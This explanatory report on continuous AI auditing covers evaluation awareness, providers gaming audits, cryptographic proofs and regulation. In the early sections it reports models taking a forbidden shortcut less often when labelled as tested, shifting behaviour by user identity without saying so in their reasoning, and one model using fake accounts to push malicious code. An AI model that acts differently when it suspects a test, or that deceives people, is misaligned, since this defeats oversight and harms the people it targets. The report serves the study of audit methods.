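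An auditor can check whether suspicion changes a model's behaviour by running the same task with and without a clear sign that it is a test. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that offered a tempting but forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The table shows how often two Claude models took the shortcut.

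| | No extra line | Told it is a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to the older model and a large difference to the newer one. This is a particular problem for continuous audits because they compare versions. An auditor who used only the labelled task would report that cheating fell by 46 percentage points between versions, but without the label it fell by 23 points. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative.

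OpenAI researchers found a gap in the other direction, with all six models they studied doing worse in safety tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in both settings. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one.

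SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a consultant's commentary, gives the figures for one model, GPT-6.1 Sol. The model succeeded 92 percent of the time when the researchers correctly told it that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 18 percent when they told it that the test was about prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or file). In the second case, it may have mistaken the genuine warnings for an attacker's text and ignored them.

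The two experiments do not necessarily conflict. The line peralice added mentioned a benchmark of agents' behaviour, so it disclosed the test and also hinted at its purpose. The models also came from different companies. Either way, an auditor cannot correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models always behave better in tests.

A model may also act on a suspicion that it is being tested without ever stating it. Anthropic looks for this with tools that read the model's internal computations. An AI judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or higher means the readings connect the suspicion to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little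 about whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. An outside auditor with black-box access could not produce the 43 percent figure, but could still run the comparison with and without a label.

During a test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic, despite their unusually good access, disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

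### Models that recognise the person asking

Many tests use invented people at invented companies. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, published evidence in *User awareness in frontier models* that a real person's name can change a model's answers. They mainly used Claude Code, which includes the account holder's email address in the text the model reads. They created 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans.

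Claude received the same four kinds of task under each user identity: predicting its own actions in ethical dilemmas, estimating its chance of solving hard problems, grading answers, and responding to borderline harmful requests. None of the tasks had anything to do with who the user was.

The effects were small on average. With the well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the hard problems. Its grades, out of 10, were also 0.11 points lower. The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so part of the effect comes from the employer's name.

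A few individuals had much larger effects. Claude's confidence in its own predictions fell by 5 points with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. That drop was nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. Claude was also suspicious of borderline requests 7.3 points less often with her and 14 points more often with Emily Bender. AI safety specialists made up only 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest total effects.

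The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Predictions were less confident for her in 22 of the models, and the difference was statistically significant in 16. When they repeated the full experiment on a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, Askell ranked only 45th by size of effect, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky ranked first. An auditor therefore cannot rely on a single list of names to avoid.

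Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed much of this. The user's identity appeared in 64 percent of the reasoning from GLM-4.6, an older model, but in less than 3 percent of the reasoning from the latest GPT and Claude models, even though their behaviour shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63 percent.

These experiments varied who seemed to be asking, but they did not show that the models recognised a test. Several of the results also concern what a model predicts about itself, so they would probably make little difference to an audit that counts wrong overdraft fees. They matter more to a well-known safety researcher who runs tests from a personal account, and to auditors who use a model as a grader, since it may be slightly harsher with one colleague than with another. A simple check is to repeat some of the prompts under the auditor's own name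 and several ordinary names.

### Providers that recognise the auditor

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that behaved differently when tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected official emissions tests. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

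The deception worked because the laboratory test followed a standard procedure that looked nothing like normal driving. Repeating the test every week would have produced more excellent results. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by attaching portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

AI audits can be easy to recognise. A monitor that sends the same short prompt every hour is cheap to run, but it stands out because few customers do anything similar. A provider might also make audit results unrepresentative without intending to deceive anyone, for example by giving a regulator's account faster servers as a courtesy or by correcting the specific answers that an audit exposed.

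A provider can also openly submit a different version of a model for evaluation than the one it releases. In April 2025 Meta entered a conversation-tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers, and it placed second. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta had described the entry as experimental, but people who saw only the ranking could easily have assumed that they would get the same model.

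A small invented example shows how badly special treatment can distort an audit. Suppose a chatbot gets 3 percent of ordinary questions wrong, and the provider sends requests that it recognises as an audit to a better model that gets 0.1 percent wrong. If it recognises nine tenths of the auditor's requests, the measured error rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.39%

The rate that customers experience is almost eight times this figure, but the auditor cannot tell that from the answers alone.

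### How far a dishonest provider can distort the result

The size of the possible distortion depends on how well the provider can tell audit requests from ordinary ones. The total variation distance, which B3IT uses to compare tokens, can also measure this. Call it *δ*. It is 0 if the two kinds of request are indistinguishable and 1 if the provider can always tell them apart. If the provider's treatment of a request depends only on what it receives, then

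|audited failure rate − ordinary failure rate| ≤ *δ*

Given a single request that is equally likely to come from an auditor or a customer, the best possible detector identifies the source correctly a fraction (1 + *δ*)/2 of the time. If it is right 55 percent of the time, *δ* is 0.1, and the audited failure rate can be wrong by at most ten percentage points. That margin is large enough to hide rare failures, since a chatbot that fails 3 percent of its customers could still show the auditor no failures. To guarantee an error of no more than 0.1 points, the auditor would need requests so similar to customers' requests that the best detector was right only 50.05 percent of the time.

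This is a worst case, and a real provider's detector would be imperfect. But *δ* has to cover everything the provider receives, including the account, the timing and any earlier requests. A hundred questions from one account are easier to recognise than one question from each of a hundred accounts. The same limit applies to a model that reacts to signs of a test.

A provider can also keep every answer it gave an auditor and later change its answers to other questions. Godinot, Trédan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that auditors cannot prevent this by choosing more informative questions if the platform's models can fit any data. In that case, no method of choosing questions beats random sampling for estimating properties such as whether two groups receive favourable decisions equally often. Auditors can do better only by making stronger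 assumptions about the model.

Language models are flexible enough to memorise many answers, so clever questions are a weak defence against a determined provider. Auditors need requests that the provider cannot recognise as part of an audit, or evidence from outside the audit.

### Making a test look like ordinary use

Some auditors already try to make their queries look like normal use. The rank-based test, for example, sends ordinary user questions and asks each only once. A rule about minimum output length is also less likely to affect such questions than one-token checks. But ordinary questions cannot cover everything an auditor may need to test, since a request for help with a weapon looks unusual whoever sends it. Auditors who spread their questions over many accounts may also break the provider's terms of service.

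A provider can make its own tests much more realistic by reusing real conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a method called Deployment Simulation, in which OpenAI's researchers take anonymised conversations that people had with an earlier model and have a new model write the next reply. These conversations contain the typing errors, changes of subject and half-explained problems of normal use, and few signs of a test.

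In trials with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted error trends 92 percent of the time and uncovered hidden misbehaviour. It can predict a trend correctly but get the failure rate wrong, and the people in the old conversations were reacting to a different model. An outside auditor could use the method with donated conversations, though the provider might recognise the auditor's account.

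### Sampling real use

An auditor can avoid staging a test by examining a random sample of the system's conversations with its users. The model may still treat some of these conversations as tests, but that does not matter, because real users get the same responses that the auditor examines.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American, September 2026) that auditors cannot rely on test environments alone. He wants them to also sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking".

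Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley computer scientist who leads Transluce, is skeptical of having people evaluate random interactions. "It doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen," he told Krywko. A random sample can include only requests that users have already made. If a new model would help someone sabotage a power station, the sample won't show this until somebody asks, and even then it will probably miss the conversation.

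Steinhardt's objection is strongest for rare and severe harms, where waiting for the first real case is unacceptable. For common faults such as wrong fees or outdated rules, Chiodo's approach gives a more trustworthy estimate of how often they occur than any staged test could. But only the provider can draw a random sample from all conversations, so an auditor has to trust the provider's selection.

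Providers have begun to combine fixed tests with ongoing monitoring. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists both, along with adversarial auditing, in which testers search for bad behaviour. The monitoring covers training and use. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that tests before release remain necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. It favours more reliance on gradual release, data from systems in use, and permission that developers have to renew.

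### Comparing the audit with users' experience

An auditor without access to the logs can compare the answers given to audit and ordinary accounts, much as researchers tested the diesel cars on ordinary roads. Suppose a consumer group writes 300 new questions for the bank's chatbot. It sends them all from its usual audit account, and on the same day 300 volunteers each send one from their own accounts. If the audit account gets 6 wrong answers and the volunteers get 24, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand tries.

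The volunteers and the auditor asked the same questions, so harder questions can't explain the gap. It could still have an innocent cause, such as the volunteers' past conversations or cheaper subscriptions. The group should match these conditions as closely as possible before accusing the bank or its provider of special treatment. It also needs new questions each time, because a provider that recognised the questions themselves would give the volunteers the same good answers as the auditor.

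### Proving which model produced an answer

Cryptography offers a stronger check on whether the provider has substituted another model. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights that ties the provider to those weights without revealing them. It then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to an answer, which lets anyone check that the committed weights produced that answer from that input without seeing the weights.

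Producing these proofs takes far more computing than producing the answers. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported proving a full run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (2025) took under 25 seconds for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Chatbots usually reply within seconds and often use much larger models, so neither system could prove every answer from a busy public service.

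Spot checks would take much less computation than proving every answer. The provider would record a commitment to every request and answer, and the auditor would later pick some at random and demand proof that the right model produced them. If the provider had used the wrong model for 5 percent of answers, 100 random checks would have a 99.4 percent chance of catching at least one of them (1 − 0.95^100). The provider must not know in advance which answers the auditor will pick.

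Special hardware offers an alternative that needs less computation. Some chips can run a model in a protected area and sign a statement about which software they loaded. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7 percent for most typical queries on Nvidia's H100 chips. Users then have to trust the chip's maker and hope that nobody breaks the protection.

Both approaches require the provider's cooperation, because it has to publish the commitment, run the extra software or hardware, and keep the necessary records. Ordinary users also need proofs, or at least random checks on their answers, because a proof given only to the auditor doesn't show which model served everyone else. The commitment should include the system prompt, since a provider could otherwise run the right model for everyone but give it different instructions for auditors. Even a perfect proof would not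 solve the problem of evaluation awareness, because the genuine model can respond differently when it recognizes a test.

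## What regulators and users are shown

Among the main laws and agreements that cover AI audits, only the EU's AI Act requires providers to gather evidence continuously, and it lets them keep most of that evidence private. The others call for an audit, or for a report after a serious incident.

| Rule | Kind of evidence | Who sees it first | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 72 | Continuous logging and monitoring by the provider | The provider; regulators can ask for it | From 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems |
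| EU Digital Services Act | Yearly independent audit, plus data access for researchers | The platform, then regulators and the public | Since August 2023 for the first platforms |
| New York City's hiring law | Yearly bias audit | The employer, then the public | Since July 2023 |
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports | A state emergency office | Since January 2026 |
| New York State's RAISE Act | Incident reports | The state | From 1 January 2027 |
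| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly independent audit | The developer | Audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Outside assessment, with no fixed frequency | The company and its board | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 |

### Continuous monitoring in the EU

The AI Act's monitoring duties cover "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is used for. Software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan usually qualifies. A bank's chatbot that only explains overdraft fees does not, so the duties would not apply to it however often it was wrong.

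Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system could become dangerous or has changed substantially. Other articles require the provider and the organisation using the system to each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Article 72 covers post-market monitoring. After a system goes on sale, its provider must keep actively and systematically collecting and analysing evidence of its performance, and use that evidence to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must also write a monitoring plan. The two articles set no failure rate, sample size or statistical test, and ETSI's specification is one way to supply them.

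Suppose the provider of a hiring tool finds that the share of women it recommends for interview has fallen from 50 to 44 percent since March. The provider has to investigate, and correct the tool if it no longer complies. A regulator can demand the logs and documents, but it would first need some reason to ask. Applicants would not see the figures. The EU's public database of high-risk systems lists each system's purpose and whether it is still on the market, but not monitoring results.

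The provider must report serious incidents to the authorities without being asked, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for the most widespread breaches or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the hiring tool could qualify.

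These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Regulators will therefore need to know when a system has changed, and providers do not always announce changes.

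### Yearly audits of large platforms

Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its legal duties, such as assessing the risks its service creates, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the company has a month to explain how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations.

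The European Commission and a national regulator receive the full audit report. The platform must publish a version within three months, but it may remove confidential information if it gives the regulators its reasons. Readers of the public version can therefore learn that an auditor was dissatisfied without seeing the evidence.

The Act also gives researchers two ways to get data. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study risks to society, under procedures that took effect in October 2025. Other qualifying researchers can get data that is already public on the platform, in real time where technically possible. Outsiders could use this second route for a continuous audit. For example, Grok answers many questions publicly on X, and a researcher could collect those answers every day, but not private conversations.

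Platforms have not always complied. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied of these rules. An employer that uses software to score or select applicants must have had the tool audited for bias within the past year and must post a summary of the audit on its website. It must also notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool.

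The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. In the earlier invented test of a hiring tool, Daniel got an interview 55.5 percent of the time and Danielle 49.5 percent. If real men and women had the same rates, women's impact ratio would be 49.5/55.5, or 0.89. Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so the employer could publish this figure and continue as before. Under an old rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so 0.89 would not raise concern even though the paired test showed that the name affected decisions.

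The summary may also leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on an audit of other employers' applicants, who could be quite different from its own.

Few employers have published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for them, as job seekers would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit.

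The other 95 percent did not necessarily break the law. The rule covers only tools that replace human judgment or outweigh it, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An employer that posts nothing may have no such tool, may think its tool is exempt or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, because an outsider cannot tell whether the employer is complying.

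The city has not resolved the uncertainty. The New York State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the city's consumer and worker protection department had received two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

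*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports auditors' experiences, based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and the companies that made the tools, and people in the industry disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, writes in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that the law appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do.

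### When publication changed something

Disclosure has worked better elsewhere. A 2018 audit called Gender Shades tested three companies' software for identifying a person's gender from a photograph. The software misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women between 21 and 35 percent of the time, far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. The researchers published the companies' names. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and added two companies that the first audit had not named.

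| Company | In the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. The two unnamed companies had error rates in 2018 close to the named companies' original rates. This suggests that publicity caused at least some of the improvement, though five companies are a small sample and the named ones were not chosen at random. Both rounds also used the same photographs, so the companies may have improved more on those photographs than in general.

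The researchers in this case chose the test, ran it without permission and published a figure for each company, so anyone could compare them. In New York City, the audited employer or its supplier arranges the test, and readers who want to compare employers have to search their websites one by one.

### Incident reports in state law

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the largest AI models and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a report that says how far outside evaluators were involved. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

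The definition is narrow. It covers events such as deaths or injuries after a model escapes its developer's control, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. It probably excludes the false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, and it certainly excludes a chatbot quoting the wrong fee to 3 percent of a bank's customers.

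The public sees little of these reports because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. From 2027 the emergency office must publish an anonymised yearly summary. Large developers also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries are the closest SB 53 comes to continuous evidence, but the public does not receive them either.

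New York State's RAISE Act imposes similar duties with a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. In both states the deadline is counted from when the company learns of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can report an incident months after it happened and still comply.

Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits and sets rules for the auditor's access and for how developers keep and publish the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026). The coalition is an advocacy group that offered input on the bill's wording. The first audits, due in 2028, will check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, so a company could pass without anyone measuring how often its chatbot is wrong.

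AI auditing also needs rules about who may call themselves an auditor. California has passed one law to develop standards for auditors and another that bars unregistered people from offering AI audits. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing system, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

### The White House Accord

At federal level the commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

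- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes what they find

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for technical controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board review by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore hire an auditor on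 time and still have no completed audit a year later.

The first layer looks like continuous monitoring, but its results go to people inside the company. The auditor also reports to the board committee. The accord gives customers no right to know what the auditor found, and the administration has no new power to make the companies comply. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding.

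Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord because it doesn't define who may carry out the assessments or what independence requires. An AI company could have its controls assessed by the firm that helped design them and still say it had kept the commitment. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from rules that require accreditation. The criticism is still correct, and readers can check it against the accord's two pages.

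The federal government's reviews of the most capable AI models are not public. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework that supports these reviews, and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to the models. Without the framework, the public cannot know which standard the reviewers applied.

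### Who pays the auditor and who chooses it

In nearly all these arrangements the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Financial audits work the same way and have the same weakness.

The Digital Services Act has the most detailed safeguards for auditor independence. An audit firm may not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. New York City bars auditors who helped develop the tool, work for the employer or the tool's supplier, or have a financial interest in either, although the fee for the audit does not disqualify them.

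These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the company can still choose the most agreeable qualified firm. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors and paying them from an industry levy, though none of the rules in the table provides for that.

CDT warns that badly designed outside assessment could miss the harms that affect people most, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. Even an accurate audit can mislead if its scope is narrow. If the bank's auditor checks only whether the chatbot leaks personal data, customers may assume that someone has also checked what it tells them about fees.

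### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls on every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this immediately.

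Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei acknowledges that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

In October Anthropic announced that a team from METR, the non-profit that had already reviewed several of its risk reports, was starting work. According to Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

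Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. It also names Accenture, a consulting firm, as one of its evaluators. The two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 in which Accenture trains its staff to use Claude and helps clients adopt it. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation, even if it owns no shares.

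Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Bank supervisors work for the state, which can compel a bank to hand over records and punish it for refusing, whereas METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it. Amodei appears to accept that a company's goodwill is not enough, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation on both auditing and embedded evaluators.

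Critics doubt that auditors embedded in a company will stay independent. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go to Friday drinks come to see the staff as friends, which makes the company harder to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

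This risk is real, and Chiodo's other advice makes it hard to avoid. He says that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. Auditors who spend their days questioning staff will get to know them. Rotating the evaluators every year or two would reduce the risk, but it would repeatedly replace people who have learned how the company works. Rotation also requires enough qualified people, and Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team.

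Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing that race.

### Who may redact the findings

Amodei's proposal lets Anthropic remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to redact narrow categories of information set in advance, such as customers' data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly that Anthropic required redactions and whether it thinks they were justified.

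Chiodo thinks a company that, in its first proposal, reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards told Krywko that redaction would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Nearly everything inside an AI company could be called "proprietary", which supports her point.

METR's reports give some early evidence that Anthropic's evaluators can disagree with the company in public. The reports concern how far AI could speed up research, which is harder to measure than a chatbot's error rate, but an output audit would need the same kind of publication rules. Early in 2026 Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. In November, in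 its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Auditors cannot always publish the evidence behind their conclusions. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

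Without that table, readers would not know how much was missing. But METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can see which one METR considers most likely but cannot form their own view. A regulator with the right to read the full version could do so without revealing the details to Anthropic's competitors. The Digital Services Act already works this way.

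Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing because nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. An auditor needs a clear claim to check, and companies rarely make one. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that researchers can work out what the standards should be. This argument applies less to everyday faults, such as misquoting an overdraft fee. Anyone can look up the correct fee, so a summary of wrong answers is useful even if the conversations stay private.

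### What reaches ordinary users

People who use an AI system, or whom it is used to assess, usually receive much less information than regulators do. A job applicant in New York City may get a notice and a web page of impact ratios. A bank customer typically sees a warning at the bottom of the chat window that AI can make mistakes, but isn't told how often it does. Since August 2026, the AI Act has also required chatbots in the EU to be designed so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.

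Large providers also run public status pages, which are updated continuously but mainly show whether a service is available and how often it returns errors. A status page can therefore show no problems even when a chatbot answers every question wrongly. Some providers publish changelogs, but these are useful only to readers who know they exist and understand how a change of model affects them.

Business customers often see more than the public does. Desai describes a new scheme for AI agents that combines quarterly technical tests with a SOC 2 examination, a standard review of a company's controls. Companies normally give SOC 2 reports to customers under a confidentiality agreement, and the public may see only a badge on the company's website.

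There is little direct research on whether people understand the results of AI audits. New York City received two complaints in two years under its law on auditing hiring tools, which suggests that few applicants use the law, perhaps because few know about it. Applicants who receive a notice also have almost no choice. Someone who needs the job is unlikely to withdraw because the impact ratio is 0.78, and the law does not guarantee another way to apply.

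Research on other kinds of disclosure gives more reason for caution. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy. The average reading time was 73 seconds, for a policy that should have taken around half an hour to read. A clause in the terms of service gave the company the user's first-born child, and 98 percent of the students missed it. Such users are unlikely to read a model report of several hundred pages, though journalists and researchers may read it on their behalf.

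Short ratings shown where people make their choice seem more promising. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 percent.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) overturned the last finding by showing that southern California had a huge salmonella outbreak shortly before the grades began. Hospital admissions would have fallen with or without the grades. A rating can therefore influence customers without making them safer, and an apparent improvement can simply reflect an unusually bad starting point.

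A single grade for the bank's chatbot would also leave out how the auditor measured it. A short notice to customers could include more in about the same space. It might state that in the first week of March an outside auditor checked 2,000 answers about fees and found 60 wrong, so the true error rate was probably between 2 and 4 percent. It could add which topics had the most errors and where to report a wrong answer. It should also give the date the model last changed, which the bank can do only if its provider shares that date.

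## Continuous and one-off audits compared

A continuous audit is good at catching common faults and changes soon after they appear. A one-off audit can go deeper, because the auditors have time to interview staff, read internal documents and test a model with its safeguards turned off. The table compares a typical continuous output audit with a thorough one-off audit.

| | Continuous output audit | Thorough one-off audit |
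|---|---|---|
| What it finds best | Common failures, and changes since the last round | Dangerous abilities, causes of faults, weak procedures |
| What it tends to miss | Anything its tests do not measure | Later changes, short-lived faults, problems that appear only in real use |
| How soon it finds a new fault | Days or weeks, if the test can detect it | At the next audit |
| Main cost | Setting it up | Skilled people's time, at every audit |
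| Access | Black-box access is often enough | Often internal documents, staff and special versions of the model |
| Human judgement | Mostly before testing starts | Throughout |

There are exceptions. A provider can continuously monitor its own model with full access, and some one-off audits consist of a few hundred prompts.

### What automation replaces

In its specification, ETSI compares its procedure with a traditional audit under ISO 19011, an international guide to auditing an organisation's management systems.

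| Phase | Traditional audit | ETSI's continuous audit |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The auditor identifies them when planning each audit | The company keeps a standing list, written before any audit runs |
| Planning | The auditor sets the scope and decides where the main risks are | The company turns the requirements into metrics and thresholds, and sets up the software |
| Evidence | Auditors interview people, observe work and review documents during a fixed period | Software collects data from logs, outputs and other records |
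| Findings | Auditors compare the evidence with the criteria, often using judgement | Software compares measurements with thresholds |
| Reporting | One formal report at the end | Frequent reports and status updates |
| Follow-up | A separate check that corrections worked | The next round of measurements |

Automation removes the interviews, most of the document review and the auditor's judgement of each finding. But software can check far more records than a person could read, apply the same rule every week, and quickly show whether a correction worked.

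Interviews can reveal problems that logs don't record. Suppose the bank's complaints staff have known for months that the chatbot misquotes a fee, but nobody has the authority to turn it off. An auditor could learn this by talking to them for an hour. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an audit that looks for such problems. It includes interview questions to check whether each person responsible for a system has done their part, and a scoring guide that covers how people built and run the system as well as how well it works.

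ETSI's procedure still needs human judgement, but most of it comes earlier than in a traditional audit. A traditional auditor can decide whether a deviation matters after seeing the evidence, while the company in ETSI's procedure decides when it sets the threshold. People still review the regular reports, but a fault that no metric covers will not appear in them.

Hourly checks for changes at one endpoint can cost less than a dollar a year, but continuous auditing is harder to set up than to run. ETSI requires a company to first have monitoring infrastructure, staff who can turn laws into machine-readable metrics, and a named owner for each system's risks. This investment makes more sense for a system that will stay in use for years than for a three-month trial.

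### How long a fault goes unnoticed

Suppose a fault appears at a random time and stays until an audit finds it. If every audit is certain to detect it, the fault lasts on average for half the interval between audits, which is about six months for yearly audits and three and a half days for weekly ones.

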